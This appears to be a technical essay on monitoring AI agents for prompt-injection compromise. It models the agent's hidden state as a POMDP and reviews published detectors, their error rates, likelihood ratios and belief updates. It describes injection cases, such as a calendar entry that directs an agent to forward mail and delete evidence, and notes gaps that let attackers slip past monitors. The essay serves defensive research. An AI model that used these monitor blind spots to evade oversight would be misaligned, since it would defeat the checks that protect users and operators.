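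Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish, and reserved 48 of them for tests of attackers who know about the defence. They ran the other 128 in each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gave 512 runs for each of four agent models:

| Agent model | Runs with an alarm | Obeyed attacks that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 (90.7%) |
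| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few to estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few to estimate |

The two columns differ because the agents refused most of the attacks, and a detector that watches calls has little to find when they refuse. But the counts of obeyed attacks, about a quarter of the runs for both GPT models, are hard to reconcile with the attack success rates given elsewhere in the paper, which are 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for GPT-5-mini without a defence. The 90.7% and 100% warrant caution until this discrepancy is resolved.

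Rassul and Rashid ran the 97 benign tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini and got no false alarms in 485 runs. They give 0.79% as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, but that treats the runs as independent, and repeating a task five times provides little evidence about tasks outside the set. The allowlist is the weak point because a designer can list every legitimate account in a fixed benchmark, but a finance office regularly pays new suppliers, and each one would trigger an alarm.

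An alarm from a fake tool is close to conclusive evidence of compromise, because no normal task needs such a tool, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the agent is clean. With GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools fired only 15 times, so they can have caught at most 12% of the 129 obeyed attacks, and most detections came from the allowlist. If a fake tool catches 12% of compromised agents and no clean ones, silence is still 88% as likely from a compromised agent as from a clean one, so it barely lowers the belief that the agent is compromised. An attacker who stays within approved tools and approved recipients triggers none of the three checks.

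### Re-running a step with a changed context

AgentSentry tests whether a proposed action depends on instructions in the retrieved content. After a tool returns, and before the agent's next action takes effect, the system saves the current state and has the agent propose its next call under up to four conditions, without executing any of the proposed calls. Two conditions keep the user's request, and two replace it with a fixed probe that asks whether the retrieved content is trying to direct the agent. In each pair, one condition leaves the retrieved content unchanged and the other removes the instructions the probe identified.

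The most direct score compares the two conditions that keep the user's request:

$$S^L = \hat p_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat p_{\text{cleaned}}(a).$$

Here $a$ is the call the agent is about to make, and $\hat p$ is the share of re-runs in which the agent proposes that call. The reported tests use a single re-run per condition, so a score of 1 means that the agent stopped proposing the call once the planted instructions were removed. The system raises an alarm if the score is 1 and the probe also elicited an attacker's action that disappears after cleaning. It can also raise an alarm when the influence of outside content grows over three successive tool returns, or when the agent proposes an action that an earlier probe elicited.

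Zhang and colleagues trace one attack in which a calendar entry tells the agent to read the user's unread mail, forward it and delete the evidence. The probe brings out this hidden goal after the first tool return, but the agent is then about to look up a contact, and it proposes the same lookup when the planted text is removed. The same pattern holds at the second tool return, when the agent is about to create the event the user wanted. At the third, the agent proposes reading the unread mail, but not when the planted text is removed. In the four-state model, the agent was exposed at the first two points and compromised at the third, and the scores separate the two states.

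No attacks succeeded in the 949 AgentDojo attack cases run for each agent model. On the 97 benign tasks, the system intervened in 2 with GPT-4o, 5 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 4 with Qwen3-Max, or 2.1% to 5.2% of tasks. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.25% to 7.25%. In a separate suite of delayed and distributed attacks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and the system intervened in 9 of 96 benign runs.

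A smaller study on OpenClaw, a platform for assistants that run on the user's own machine, comes closest to providing the figures a controller needs. Its detector raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 benign ones, so an alarm was about 28 times as likely in an attacked workflow. But with only two false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11.5%, and the ratio from about 8 to 230. The study also compares attacked with benign workflows, which isn't quite the same as comparing compromised with clean agents.

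On benign tasks with Qwen3-Max, the re-runs increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0. The method is designed to detect instructions, so it can also miss false facts, such as an attacker's address in an ordinary field of a record. This matters for payments because an invoice with a fraudulent account number and no instructions could pass the test.

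### Reading the whole trajectory

*DriftNet* uses only the log. For each step, it uses a ready-made text encoder to convert the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the parameters and the result into a list of numbers. It adds four features that describe whether the parameters contain email addresses or web links outside the user's known contacts. A network with under two million trained parameters then processes all the steps together. It classifies the whole run and labels each step as benign, an injection point, hijacked or a failed injection.

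The training data come from *AgentDrift*, which contains 12,536 synthetic runs with 71,024 labelled steps. Besides benign and attacked runs, it has 1,500 in which the agent resists an injection and 1,500 in which legitimate content resembles an attack. These look-alikes also fooled the language model that screened the data, and the researchers checked 1,200 runs by hand. On 1,722 test runs built from tasks absent from the training set, *DriftNet* flagged:

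| Type of run | Flagged as compromised |
|---|---|
| Attack that the agent followed | 763 of 775 (98.5%) |
| Benign | 8 of 525 (1.5%) |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 0 of 218 (0%) |
| Look-alike | 6 of 204 (2.9%) |

These are rates per run. Per step, the detector found 99.1% of the hijacked steps, and 97.6% of the steps it flagged were hijacked. It flagged 93.2% of the runs with delayed attacks, compared with 17.1% for a simple baseline that counts suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

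The results may not carry over to real agents. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the runs, and each run takes place in an invented world with its own names and companies. Runs from the same world tend to belong to the same category. A lookup table from world to category would classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always answering "not compromised". *DriftNet*'s input includes those names, so some of its accuracy on whole runs could come from the link between names and categories.

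Timing is a bigger obstacle for a runtime controller. The detector uses later steps to label each step, and the researchers tested it only on finished logs. In the finance example, it would report the stolen invoices after they had left the company. Running it on the unfinished log at every step might give earlier warnings, but the step labels would be harder to assign. An injection point and a failed injection both contain planted text, but they differ in whether the agent later obeys it. At step 3, the assistant has just opened the planted mail and hasn't yet acted on it.

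### From published rates to an observation model

The observation model needs rates per step, for each hidden state and each mitigation. Published results usually differ from this in several ways.

Some published measures depend on the benchmark's share of attacks. *DriftNet* is right 98.2% of the time when it flags a run in the test set, where 45% of runs are compromised. If the detector's error rates stayed the same but only 1% of a company's runs were compromised, about 40% of its alarms would be correct, falling to about 6% if only 0.1% were compromised. The error rates within each category carry over better to other settings, but even the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of cases, since look-alikes trigger about twice as many alarms as other benign runs.

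A per-task false-alarm rate measured on short tasks also can't be used as a per-session rate for long sessions. AgentSentry's false-alarm rate with Qwen3-Max is 4.1% per task, and a task takes about 4.5 model calls without the defence. If each call had an independent and equal chance of a false alarm, that chance would be about 0.9%. A 50-step session with a clean assistant would then have about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure may be lower, because false alarms probably cluster on certain tasks.

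Longer sessions don't explain every gap. The ProtectAI classifier flagged 2.1% of benign English prompts in Rassul and Rashid's test, but it led to wrong interventions in 61% to 65% of benign tasks in Zhang and colleagues' test. A task would need more than 40 independent texts, each with a 2.1% chance of an alarm, to reach that rate. Either the tool results in AgentDojo must be much harder for the classifier than the short prompts were, or the classifier must have been configured differently in the two tests. In both cases, a designer has to measure false alarms on the assistant's own mail and files.

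The rates also change with the agent's model, even when the detector stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that restricts the agent to a list of tools chosen for the task. It interfered with 17.5% of benign tasks when the agent used GPT-4o and 95.9% when it used Qwen3-Max. In Rassul and Rashid's main evaluation, with 512 runs per model, the fake tools fired 59 times with GPT-5-mini and never with Llama 3.3. A company that switches its assistant to a new model should therefore re-estimate the observation model. Mitigations also affect the rates. For example, once the controller withdraws the message tool, the lack of an alert from a check on message recipients is no longer evidence that the assistant is clean.

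If a model has only clean and compromised states, no single pair of error rates describes a detector of hostile text throughout a session. Suppose the detector fires on 90% of steps when planted text is in the context and on 2% when it isn't. The two-state model counts an exposed assistant as clean, so the alarm rate for "clean" assistants rises as more of them are exposed. With the transition probabilities of the four-state example, about 3% of uncompromised assistants are exposed after the first step, and an alarm is about 19 times as likely for a compromised assistant as for an uncompromised one. After 20 steps, about 36% are exposed, and an alarm is only 2.7 times as likely. The designer can fix this by keeping the exposed state and giving it its own alarm rate.

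A detector's score may not be a probability of compromise, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Twelve of *DriftNet*'s 14 false alarms had scores above 0.99, and 11 of its 12 misses had scores below 0.12. The paper advises treating the score as a decision unless the operator calibrates it on separate data. A controller with several detectors also has to merge their results, and the detectors often respond to the same piece of text.

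### What one strong alert is worth

Suppose the designer has dealt with these problems and has a strong alert for the finance assistant that is 20 times likelier under compromise than under a clean state. This likelihood ratio is illustrative, though of the same order as the 28 in the OpenClaw study. After the first step, the example's hazard rate gives a 1% chance of compromise. If the strong alert then appears, Bayes' rule gives

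$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{20 \times 0.01}{20 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.20}{1.19} \approx 0.168.$$

An alert raises the belief that the assistant is compromised from 1% to only about 17%. Before the alert, clean assistants outnumber compromised ones by 99 to 1. A compromised assistant is 20 times as likely as a clean one to trigger the alert, so among assistants that trigger it, the ratio of clean to compromised is 99 to 20. Roughly five in six alerts at this stage are therefore false.

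The result depends heavily on the starting belief. The same alert would raise a belief of 0.1% to about 2%, and a belief of 10% to about 69%. The controller might reach 10% by accumulating weaker signals over earlier steps. To raise a belief of 1% to 50%, a single alert would have to be 99 times likelier with a compromise than without one. A controller that ended the session at every strong alert would therefore interrupt mostly innocent work, even with a detector that would count as accurate in many published evaluations.

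## Reducing detector output to a workable set of observations

The strong alert was a single symbol with a known likelihood ratio. A company that runs several detectors gets a mix of outputs at each step, such as a score from a text classifier, a verdict from a language-model monitor and the result of a recipient check. To apply Bayes' rule to this combined output, the controller needs its probability for a clean assistant and for a compromised one. To make those probabilities possible to estimate, the designer has to reduce the output to a small enough set of observations.

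### Why the full output is too large

Raw text doesn't work as an observation because almost every email is unique, so nobody can count how often a particular email arrives while the assistant is clean.

Detector outputs are more regular, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added detector. Five detectors that each report one of four levels have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint outcomes. The probabilities within each state sum to one, so each state has 1,023 free probabilities and two states have 2,046. If the probabilities also differ across five mitigations, the designer must specify 10,230. An observation with three possible symbols needs 4 free probabilities for the two states, or 20 across the five mitigations.

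The larger model also fails when data are short. With 1,000 labelled clean steps and 1,024 possible outcomes, many outcomes never appear. If one of them appears on a single compromised step, its estimated likelihood ratio is infinite, and the next time it occurs the controller becomes certain of a compromise. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024), which models a defender deciding when to restore hacked servers, assumes that every observation has a nonzero probability in every state. A designer can enforce this by adding one to every count before computing frequencies, but the 1,024 added counts would outnumber the 1,000 real ones.

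Network defenders also have to choose between a detailed set of observations and a small one. In one of Hammar's models, each observation consists of the numbers of severe alerts, warning alerts and login attempts in a time step. If each number could take 100 values, there would be a million possible observations. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* instead uses one number, a count of alerts weighted by priority. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), a survey, explains that dividing observations too finely slows the computation of good policies, while dividing them too coarsely lumps together observations that call for different decisions.

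One way to keep all five detectors is to assume that they err independently once the state is fixed:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_5 \mid s) = P(o_1 \mid s)\,P(o_2 \mid s)\cdots P(o_5 \mid s).$$

Each detector then needs three free probabilities per state, for a total of $5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$. But the belief will be wrong whenever detectors share inputs, because the same misleading phrase can trigger several of them at once.

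### What the belief takes from an observation

With two hidden states, the designer can compress the output much further and lose nothing. Let $b$ be the probability of compromise just before an observation $o$ arrives. Let $p_1(o)$ be the probability of $o$ if the assistant is compromised, and $p_0(o)$ its probability if the assistant is clean. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

$$b' = \frac{b\,p_1(o)}{b\,p_1(o) + (1-b)\,p_0(o)}.$$

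Dividing the top and bottom by $p_0(o)$ gives

$$b' = \frac{b\,L(o)}{b\,L(o) + 1 - b}, \qquad L(o) = \frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}.$$

The observation affects the belief update only through its likelihood ratio $L(o)$, so two outcomes with the same ratio change any given starting belief in the same way.

It remains to check that a merged symbol keeps that ratio. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ both have the ratio $L$, the ratio for "either $o_1$ or $o_2$" is

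$$\frac{p_1(o_1)+p_1(o_2)}{p_0(o_1)+p_0(o_2)} = \frac{L\,p_0(o_1)+L\,p_0(o_2)}{p_0(o_1)+p_0(o_2)} = L.$$

The controller reaches the same belief with the merged symbol as with the original outcomes. Merging therefore changes none of its decisions, because the policy depends on the detectors only through the belief. This holds only if the ratios match under every mitigation.

A two-state controller can treat an odd phrase in an email and a message to a new recipient as one symbol if each is five times as likely when the agent is compromised as when it is not. The controller should still log which one occurred, because a person who reviews a held payment will want to know.

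If the ratios differ, the merged ratio is their average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs with a clean assistant. Merging a rare, informative outcome with a common, harmless one can therefore weaken the evidence the rare one provides. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) formalises such merging as an "abstract observation model", which spreads a group's total probability evenly over its members, so each has the merged ratio.

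With $k$ hidden states, the same argument requires $k-1$ ratios, one for each state other than the clean one:

$$b'(s_i) = \frac{b(s_i)\,L_i(o)}{\sum_j b(s_j)\,L_j(o)}, \qquad L_i(o) = \frac{P(o \mid s_i)}{P(o \mid s_{\text{clean}})}.$$

Two outcomes can be merged without loss only if all $k-1$ ratios agree (the clean state's ratio is always 1). The detector from the last section that fires on 90% of steps with planted text in the context and 2% of other steps has a ratio of 45 for both exposed and compromised assistants. Suppose that an attempted payment to an unknown account is also 45 times as likely from a compromised assistant as from a clean one, but no more likely from an exposed assistant than from a clean one. A controller with only clean and compromised states can merge these two signals, but one that also has an exposed state can't, because only the payment attempt helps distinguish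 an assistant that has begun to obey the planted text from one that has only been exposed to it.

### Three symbols for the finance assistant

In the running example, a fixed rule maps each combination of detector outputs to one of three symbols: quiet, weak alert or strong alert. The rule might produce a strong alert when a recipient check fires on a message that follows a flagged email, and a weak alert when only one of the two occurs. The probabilities below, like the hazard rate, are invented.

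| Symbol | Probability if clean | Probability if compromised | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the symbol, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| Weak alert | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| Strong alert | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 16.8% |

The detector is quiet on half of a compromised assistant's steps, because much of what the assistant does looks like ordinary work. A quiet step is still mild evidence that the assistant is clean, and nearly halves a 1% belief that it is compromised.

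The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well an observation separates the two states. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the observations that a compromised assistant produces:

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_o p_1(o)\,\ln\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}.$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For the three symbols,

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.90} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.09} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01} \approx -0.294 + 0.361 + 0.599 = 0.666 \text{ nats per step}.$$

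The logarithm is convenient because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of compromise by the likelihood ratio $L$, which adds $\ln L$ to the log-odds. Raising the believed probability of compromise from 1% to 50% takes $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ nats of evidence. If the readings are independent from step to step, those from a compromised assistant provide that much evidence in about seven steps on average.

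Merging outcomes lowers the divergence if their ratios differ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Suppose the designer wants a single alarm bit instead of three symbols. If the bit records only whether there was a strong alert, the divergence falls by 36% to 0.429 nats per step, and collecting the same amount of evidence takes about 11 steps. If it records whether there was any alert, the divergence falls by 23% to 0.511 nats per step, and collecting that evidence takes about nine steps.

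The "any alert" bit keeps more information because weak alerts are common under compromise, and the "strong or not" bit counts them as slight evidence that the assistant is clean. But the "any alert" bit has a likelihood ratio of only 5, so a strong alert that would have raised the belief in compromise from 1% to 17% now raises it to 4.8%. If a large payment is waiting at that moment, a larger update from one strong alert may be more useful to the controller than more information on average over many steps.

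Network researchers use the same measure to choose which metrics to monitor. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) computes the divergence of each of the hundreds of metrics that its test platform collects at every time step, and finds that alerts from the intrusion detection system carry the most information. It puts the no-intrusion distribution first, so the divergence measures how quickly evidence builds up in favour of a clean system. In that direction, the three symbols above give 0.391 nats instead of 0.666, so a designer comparing published values has to check the direction. Ranking metrics one at a time also doesn't account for overlap between them, so the two best metrics may be near copies of each other.

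### When a merge changes a decision

The divergence does not depend on how the controller uses the information. Hoey and Poupart (2005), in *Solving POMDPs with Continuous or Large Discrete Observation Spaces*, argue that a decision maker only has to distinguish observations that would change its policy. If two observations lead to the same plan, merging them does not make its decisions worse, even when their likelihood ratios differ.

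"The same plan" covers the controller's next action and everything it would do afterwards. Suppose the finance controller holds payments when the belief exceeds 10%. From a belief of 1%, a quiet step leads to 0.6% and a weak alert to 3.3%, so the controller releases a payment in either case. If the next step produces a weak alert, the belief rises to 10.1% after the earlier weak alert but only to 1.8% after the quiet step, so the controller would hold a payment in the first case and release it in the second. A controller that had merged the two symbols could not tell these histories apart. These figures leave out the small chance of a new compromise between the steps.

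Hoey and Poupart find the right groups of observations while they compute the policy. In their small example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, at positions −1 and 1, and a noisy microphone estimates where the sound comes from. For a listener who already gives the left door an 85% chance of hiding the tiger, and who compares three candidate plans, the useful boundaries are 0.28 and 1.33, rather than the obvious split at 0 into "left" and "right". The listener should open the right door if the reading is below 0.28, open the left door if it is above 1.33, and listen again if it is in between.

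They also simulated a system that prompts people with cognitive difficulties through washing their hands, using an overhead camera and a water-flow sensor. A policy computed with decision-based groups earned an average reward of 13.7, compared with 4.7 for a policy that sorted each reading in advance by the state that made it most likely. A designer sorts readings in the same way by setting a detector to report "attack" whenever its reading is more likely under attack than not. The gap was measured on one simulated task, and its size may not carry over to other problems. The method is also harder to apply than a fixed set of symbols, because a grouping is lossless only for a particular belief and a particular set of plans. Before merging two symbols, a designer can still check whether any realistic sequence of later observations would make the controller act differently.

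### Counting one alert twice

Suppose a text classifier and a language-model monitor both read the planted email, and both raise a strong alert with a ratio of 20. If the controller treats the alerts as independent, it multiplies the ratios and gets 400. The belief jumps from 1% to

$$\frac{400 \times 0.01}{400 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.80.$$

If the second detector fires whenever the first one does, its alert adds no information, and the correct belief is still 17%. But a third copy of the same alert would raise the controller's belief to 99%, and the company would be ending sessions over a single suspicious phrase.

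Most pairs of detectors fall between full independence and perfect duplication. The correct factor for the second alert is its probability given the first alert when the assistant is compromised, divided by the same conditional probability when the assistant is clean. Suppose the second detector also fires on 90% of the first one's alerts under compromise and on 50% of them when the assistant is clean, because wording that triggers a false alert in one often triggers one in the other. The factor is then 1.8, the combined ratio is 36, and the belief reaches 27%.

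The same mistake makes a lack of alerts look too reassuring. If an attacker's wording gets past one text detector, it will probably get past others trained on similar examples. If five detectors raise no alert, each with a ratio of 0.56, treating them as independent would lower a belief of 10% to 0.6%. If all five repeat the same evidence, the belief should fall only to 5.8%.

Hoey and Poupart found this kind of dependence in the handwashing task. Readings that are independent given the state can be processed one at a time, which keeps the model small. The water sensor and the camera met that condition, but the camera's horizontal and vertical coordinates did not, so Hoey and Poupart had to treat those coordinates jointly. A designer can similarly group detectors by the input they read. If two of the five detectors read the same email, the designer can model their 16 joint outcomes directly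 and treat the other three as independent. This takes $15 + 3 \times 3 = 24$ free probabilities per state, or 48 for two states.

A simpler remedy is to define the three symbols first and then measure how often each occurs. If two text detectors often err together, the measured false-alarm rate of the strong symbol already includes those joint errors, so the designer does not have to work out how the detectors depend on each other within a step. The designer still has to handle dependence between steps separately when the controller updates its belief over a session.

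### Estimating and calibrating the ratios

The ratio of 20 depends on a false-alarm rate of 1%, and rare events are hard to estimate. In 1,000 clean steps, the designer would expect about ten strong alerts. With that count, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.38% to 1.62% for the false-alarm rate. Even if the 20% detection rate were known exactly, the likelihood ratio could be from about 12 to 52. An exact binomial interval, which suits small counts better, gives about 11 to 42. Under the normal approximation, the belief after one strong alert might be as low as 11% or as high as 34%.

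Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, would require about 9,500 clean steps. A rate of 0.1% would require about 96,000. These figures assume independent steps, but steps from the same session tend to resemble each other, so the actual number needed is higher. Estimating the detection rate adds further error, and labelled compromised steps are usually much scarcer than clean ones.

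Splitting the data by mitigation makes the shortage worse. The designer can pool steps across mitigations that don't change the detectors' inputs, such as holding a payment for approval, but needs separate estimates for mitigations that do, such as withdrawing the message tool. The number of free probabilities for three symbols is therefore between 4 and 20.

The designer should also check that the ratios rise from one level to the next, as the example's ratios of 0.56, 3.3 and 20 do. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* uses a condition of this kind to prove that the best policy is a threshold on the belief. If a "high" level has a lower estimated ratio than a "medium" one, the difference may be noise, in which case merging the two levels would lose little information.

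A single numerical score can replace the symbols if it is calibrated, which means that among all steps with a score of 0.7, about 70% really are compromised. The designer tests this on labelled data that played no part in training the detector, by grouping the steps into score bands and counting the compromised ones in each. A calibrated score still contains the share of compromised steps in the data behind it, and the controller has to remove that share before using the score as evidence. If $s$ is the score and $r$ is the share,

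$$L = \frac{s/(1-s)}{r/(1-r)}.$$

Suppose the score is 0.95 and half the steps in the calibration data were compromised. The likelihood ratio is then 19, and a belief of 1% rises to about 16%. A controller that used 0.95 as the new belief would be assuming that half of all steps in the finance office are compromised.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. A detector that gives every step the average rate of compromise is perfectly calibrated, but all its likelihood ratios equal 1. With two states, a score keeps all the detectors' information about the state only if it equals the probability of compromise given everything they reported. Calibration also can't separate cases that receive the same score, such as real attacks and false alarms that *DriftNet* scores equally high.

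### A composite score in practice: ClawSentry

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei et al., 2026) describes a security gateway for agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which run commands on a user's machine. The gateway rates each action on six dimensions and combines the ratings into one score. It is a good test of these ideas because its designers had to deal with overlapping signals, although they didn't set out to build a POMDP.

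| Dimension | What it rates | Where it would fit in a POMDP controller |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | Danger of the tool | Visible fact |
| $D_2$ | Sensitivity of the file or resource | Visible fact |
| $D_3$ | Danger of the specific command | Visible fact |
| $D_4$ | Recent high-risk events in the session, or unusually frequent calls | Mostly in the belief already |
| $D_5$ | Distrust of the agent or workspace | Starting belief or hazard rate |
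| $D_6$ | Signs of injected instructions | Observation |

Let $M$ be the maximum of the three danger and sensitivity ratings, $D_1$ to $D_3$. In the high-security setting used for benchmarks, the score is

$$S = \left(0.40\,M + 0.25\,D_4 + 0.15\,D_5\right)\left(1 + 0.70 \times \frac{D_6}{3}\right).$$

A score of 0.50 counts as medium risk, 1.20 as high and 1.80 as critical. The gateway therefore reduces six ratings to four ordered levels.

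Wang and colleagues take the largest rating to avoid double counting. A shell command that deletes a password file, for example, scores highly for its tool, its target and its wording, but all three ratings reflect the same effect. Feeding the whole score into a belief update would bring double counting back through $D_4$. The belief already includes the earlier alerts, so each new score would add them again while they remained in the gateway's window, which is 300 seconds in the benchmark setting.

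Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 3. The finance assistant tries to send invoices to an outside address, and the largest of the three danger ratings is 2. With the other dimensions at 0, the score is 0.80, or medium. If the gateway also finds the strongest possible signs of injection, the score rises to 1.36, or high. But when the assistant only opens the planted email, all the danger ratings may be 0, which makes the score 0 however suspicious the email is. The gateway has other rules for this case, since signs of injection can cancel the shortcut that normally clears harmless reads. But a controller that received only the score would miss the best early evidence of exposure.

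The score also mixes how harmful an action could be with how likely it is that something has gone wrong, so an employee's own request for a risky but legitimate action can produce a high score. In a POMDP, the potential harm belongs in the cost function. If it also raises the belief that the assistant is compromised, the controller counts the danger of a payment twice, once as evidence and once as a consequence. The danger ratings are evidence of compromise only to the extent that compromised assistants make dangerous calls more often than clean ones.

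Wang and colleagues present the score as a way to route actions to further review and support audits, and don't claim it is a probability. A controller would need to know how often each score level occurs with clean agents and with compromised ones, but they don't report this. In one set of tests, with sessions drawn entirely from a benchmark of malicious add-on packages, the gateway sent 1,036 of 8,310 events (about 12.5%) to a second tier that uses a language model. Without a matching rate for clean sessions, this figure can't be converted into a likelihood ratio.

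The package review that runs before an agent first uses an add-on has measured error rates. With one reviewing model, it blocked all 48 malicious packages and 4 of 53 clean ones. With another, it blocked 43 of the 48 and 3 of the 53. A malicious package was about 13 to 16 times as likely to be blocked as a clean one. These ratios could help set the starting belief for a session that uses a particular package, but they are of little use for estimating the assistant's state at step 7. The ratios are also quite uncertain because so few clean packages were blocked.

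Calibrating the score itself would be fairly simple in principle. The designer would run labelled clean and compromised sessions, record the level at every step, and estimate six free probabilities for each mitigation. It would be better to recompute the score without $D_4$ before doing this.

### Pooling flags into a rate

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines detectors by counting. It sorts proposed tool calls into ordered levels. A rule engine approves calls with risk scores below 0.3, blocks those scoring 0.7 or more, and sends the rest to a language model, which labels them safe, uncertain or unsafe. A separate monitor pools injection alerts, unsafe verdicts and blocked calls into one violation rate over the last 20 actions. If the rate exceeds 0.3, later actions get closer scrutiny.

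Counting every flag equally can hide large differences in evidence. For example, if 6 of the finance assistant's 20 steps raise alerts and the other 14 are quiet, the violation rate is 0.3 whether the alerts are weak or strong. Assuming the assistant stayed in one state throughout and the readings were independent, six weak alerts would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.37, which is mild evidence that the assistant is clean. Six strong alerts would give a ratio of about 17,000.

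Detectors can also raise flags for reasons other than compromise. Lin and colleagues ran 200 tasks without an attack and 200 under each of five attacks. With a single agent running DeepSeek-Chat, the defence blocked 174 actions in the runs without an attack and between 157 and 280 under each attack, with an average of 196. The number of blocked actions barely distinguished attacked runs from unattacked ones, probably in large part because the right response to 63% of the benchmark's tasks is to refuse the request. Blocking those actions is useful, but it is weak evidence that an attacker has taken over the agent. The violation rate does less damage in this defence, where it only triggers more checking, than it would if it were used as the belief that the agent is compromised.

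### Choosing among five designs

| Observation design | Free probabilities for two states under one mitigation | What the controller keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm bit | 2 | Whether anything crossed a threshold | Weak and strong evidence look the same |
| Ordered levels | 4 for three levels | Rough strength of the evidence | The rarest level is hard to estimate |
| Vector assumed independent | 30 for five detectors with four levels | Every detector's level | Shared inputs lead to double counting |
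| One calibrated score | 2 for a fitted logistic curve, 18 for ten score bands | Everything relevant, if the score uses all detector output well | Needs labelled data and goes out of date when the agent or its inputs change |
| Written summary | No fixed list of outcomes to count | Context, such as who sent the email and what it asked for | No measurable likelihood ratio |

A written summary, such as the one in Singh and colleagues' trust agent, may help a human reviewer more than any of the other designs. If the controller needs a number, a calibrated classifier can convert the summary into a score or a set of levels.

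The best choice depends mainly on how much labelled data the company has. With about 1,000 clean steps, three ordered levels are close to the limit. A fourth level for alerts that occur on 0.1% of clean steps would appear about once in the data, so the designer couldn't tell whether its ratio was 50 or 500. A calibrated score becomes practical with tens of thousands of labelled steps, provided enough of them are compromised. If the model has an exposed state, the designer needs at least two numbers or a richer set of symbols, because a single compromise score can't also show whether planted text is merely present.

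## Updating the belief during a session

Once each symbol has a likelihood ratio, the controller can update its belief at each step using only the previous belief, the last mitigation and the new symbol. In the finance example, the ratios are 0.56 for a quiet step, 3.3 for a weak alert and 20 for a strong alert, and the hazard rate is 0.01.

### Predict, then correct

The controller first predicts how the hidden state may have moved since the last step, given the mitigation $a$ that was in force:

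$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

It then corrects that prediction with the new observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}.$$

In the two-state model, $b$ is the probability of compromise, $h$ is the hazard rate, and a compromised assistant stays compromised. The two steps become

$$\bar b = b + (1-b)h, \qquad b' = \frac{L(o)\,\bar b}{L(o)\,\bar b + 1 - \bar b}.$$

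The calculation is shorter in odds. If $\omega = b/(1-b)$ is the odds of compromise, then

$$\omega' = L(o)\,\frac{\omega + h}{1-h}.$$

The controller adds the hazard rate to the odds, divides by $1-h$, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the assistant starts the session clean, so the belief is 0, and the first four steps produce two weak alerts, then a strong alert, then another weak alert. At the first step, the odds go from 0 to $0.01/0.99 = 0.0101$, and the weak alert raises them to 0.0337, a probability of 0.033.

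| Step | Symbol | Predicted belief | Belief after the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak alert | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 2 | Weak alert | 0.042 | 0.128 |
| 3 | Strong alert | 0.137 | 0.760 |
| 4 | Weak alert | 0.763 | 0.915 |

A strong alert raises the belief to 76% here because two weak alerts came before it, whereas at the first step of a session it would raise the belief to only 17%. Even after all four alerts, about one in twelve sessions with these readings is innocent.

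The result still depends on the hazard rate. With a rate of 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, the same four alerts give a final belief of 51%. A designer who knows the hazard rate only to within a factor of ten should run the trace at both values before choosing how the controller responds to a given belief.

The prediction step is easy to leave out. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) corrects an earlier version of its algorithm that omitted it. In the finance example, a controller without this step would start at 0 and stay there, since no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero. If it started at 1% instead, a strong alert after ten quiet steps would raise its belief to only about 0.06%, compared with 32% for a controller that allows for new compromises.

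### What a quiet session shows

Each quiet step multiplies the odds by 0.56, but the hazard adds a little back. The two effects balance when

$$\omega^{*} = \frac{L h}{1-h-L} = \frac{0.556 \times 0.01}{0.99 - 0.556} \approx 0.0128,$$

which is a belief of about 1.3%. However long the session stays quiet, the belief settles there and not at zero, because the assistant may have become compromised at the latest step.

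This floor depends on how strongly a check's silence indicates that the assistant is clean. If the check is 88% as likely to stay silent for a compromised assistant as for a clean one, the belief settles at about 7.4%. If silence carries no information, there is no floor, and the belief rises with the hazard alone, to 39.5% after 50 steps.

Quiet steps also reverse the effect of earlier alerts. After the four alerts in the table, five quiet steps would bring the belief below 50%, and nine would bring it below 10%. This is correct under the model, because a compromised assistant would produce nine quiet steps in a row only about one time in 500. But an attack that waits for several ordinary steps before doing harm can easily produce nine quiet steps, and the two-state model would count them as evidence that the assistant is not compromised.

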